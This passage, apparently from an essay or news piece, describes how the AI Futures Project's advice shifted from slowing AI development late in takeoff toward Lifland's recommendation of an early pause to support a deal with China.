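The AI Futures Project's advice has moved towards stopping early. In August it wrote that it cared most about slowing down late in takeoff, and its members disagreed about whether to start slowing aggressively at once. Even then they saw reasons to begin early: regulators would gain experience, a government that planned to wait might never act, and thieves would have less powerful models to steal while security improved. By December Lifland was recommending a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain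 time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, American developers would resume and go as slowly as they could without losing to China. Under this plan, the lead is more useful for getting rivals to stop than for allowing a few months of safety work at the end.
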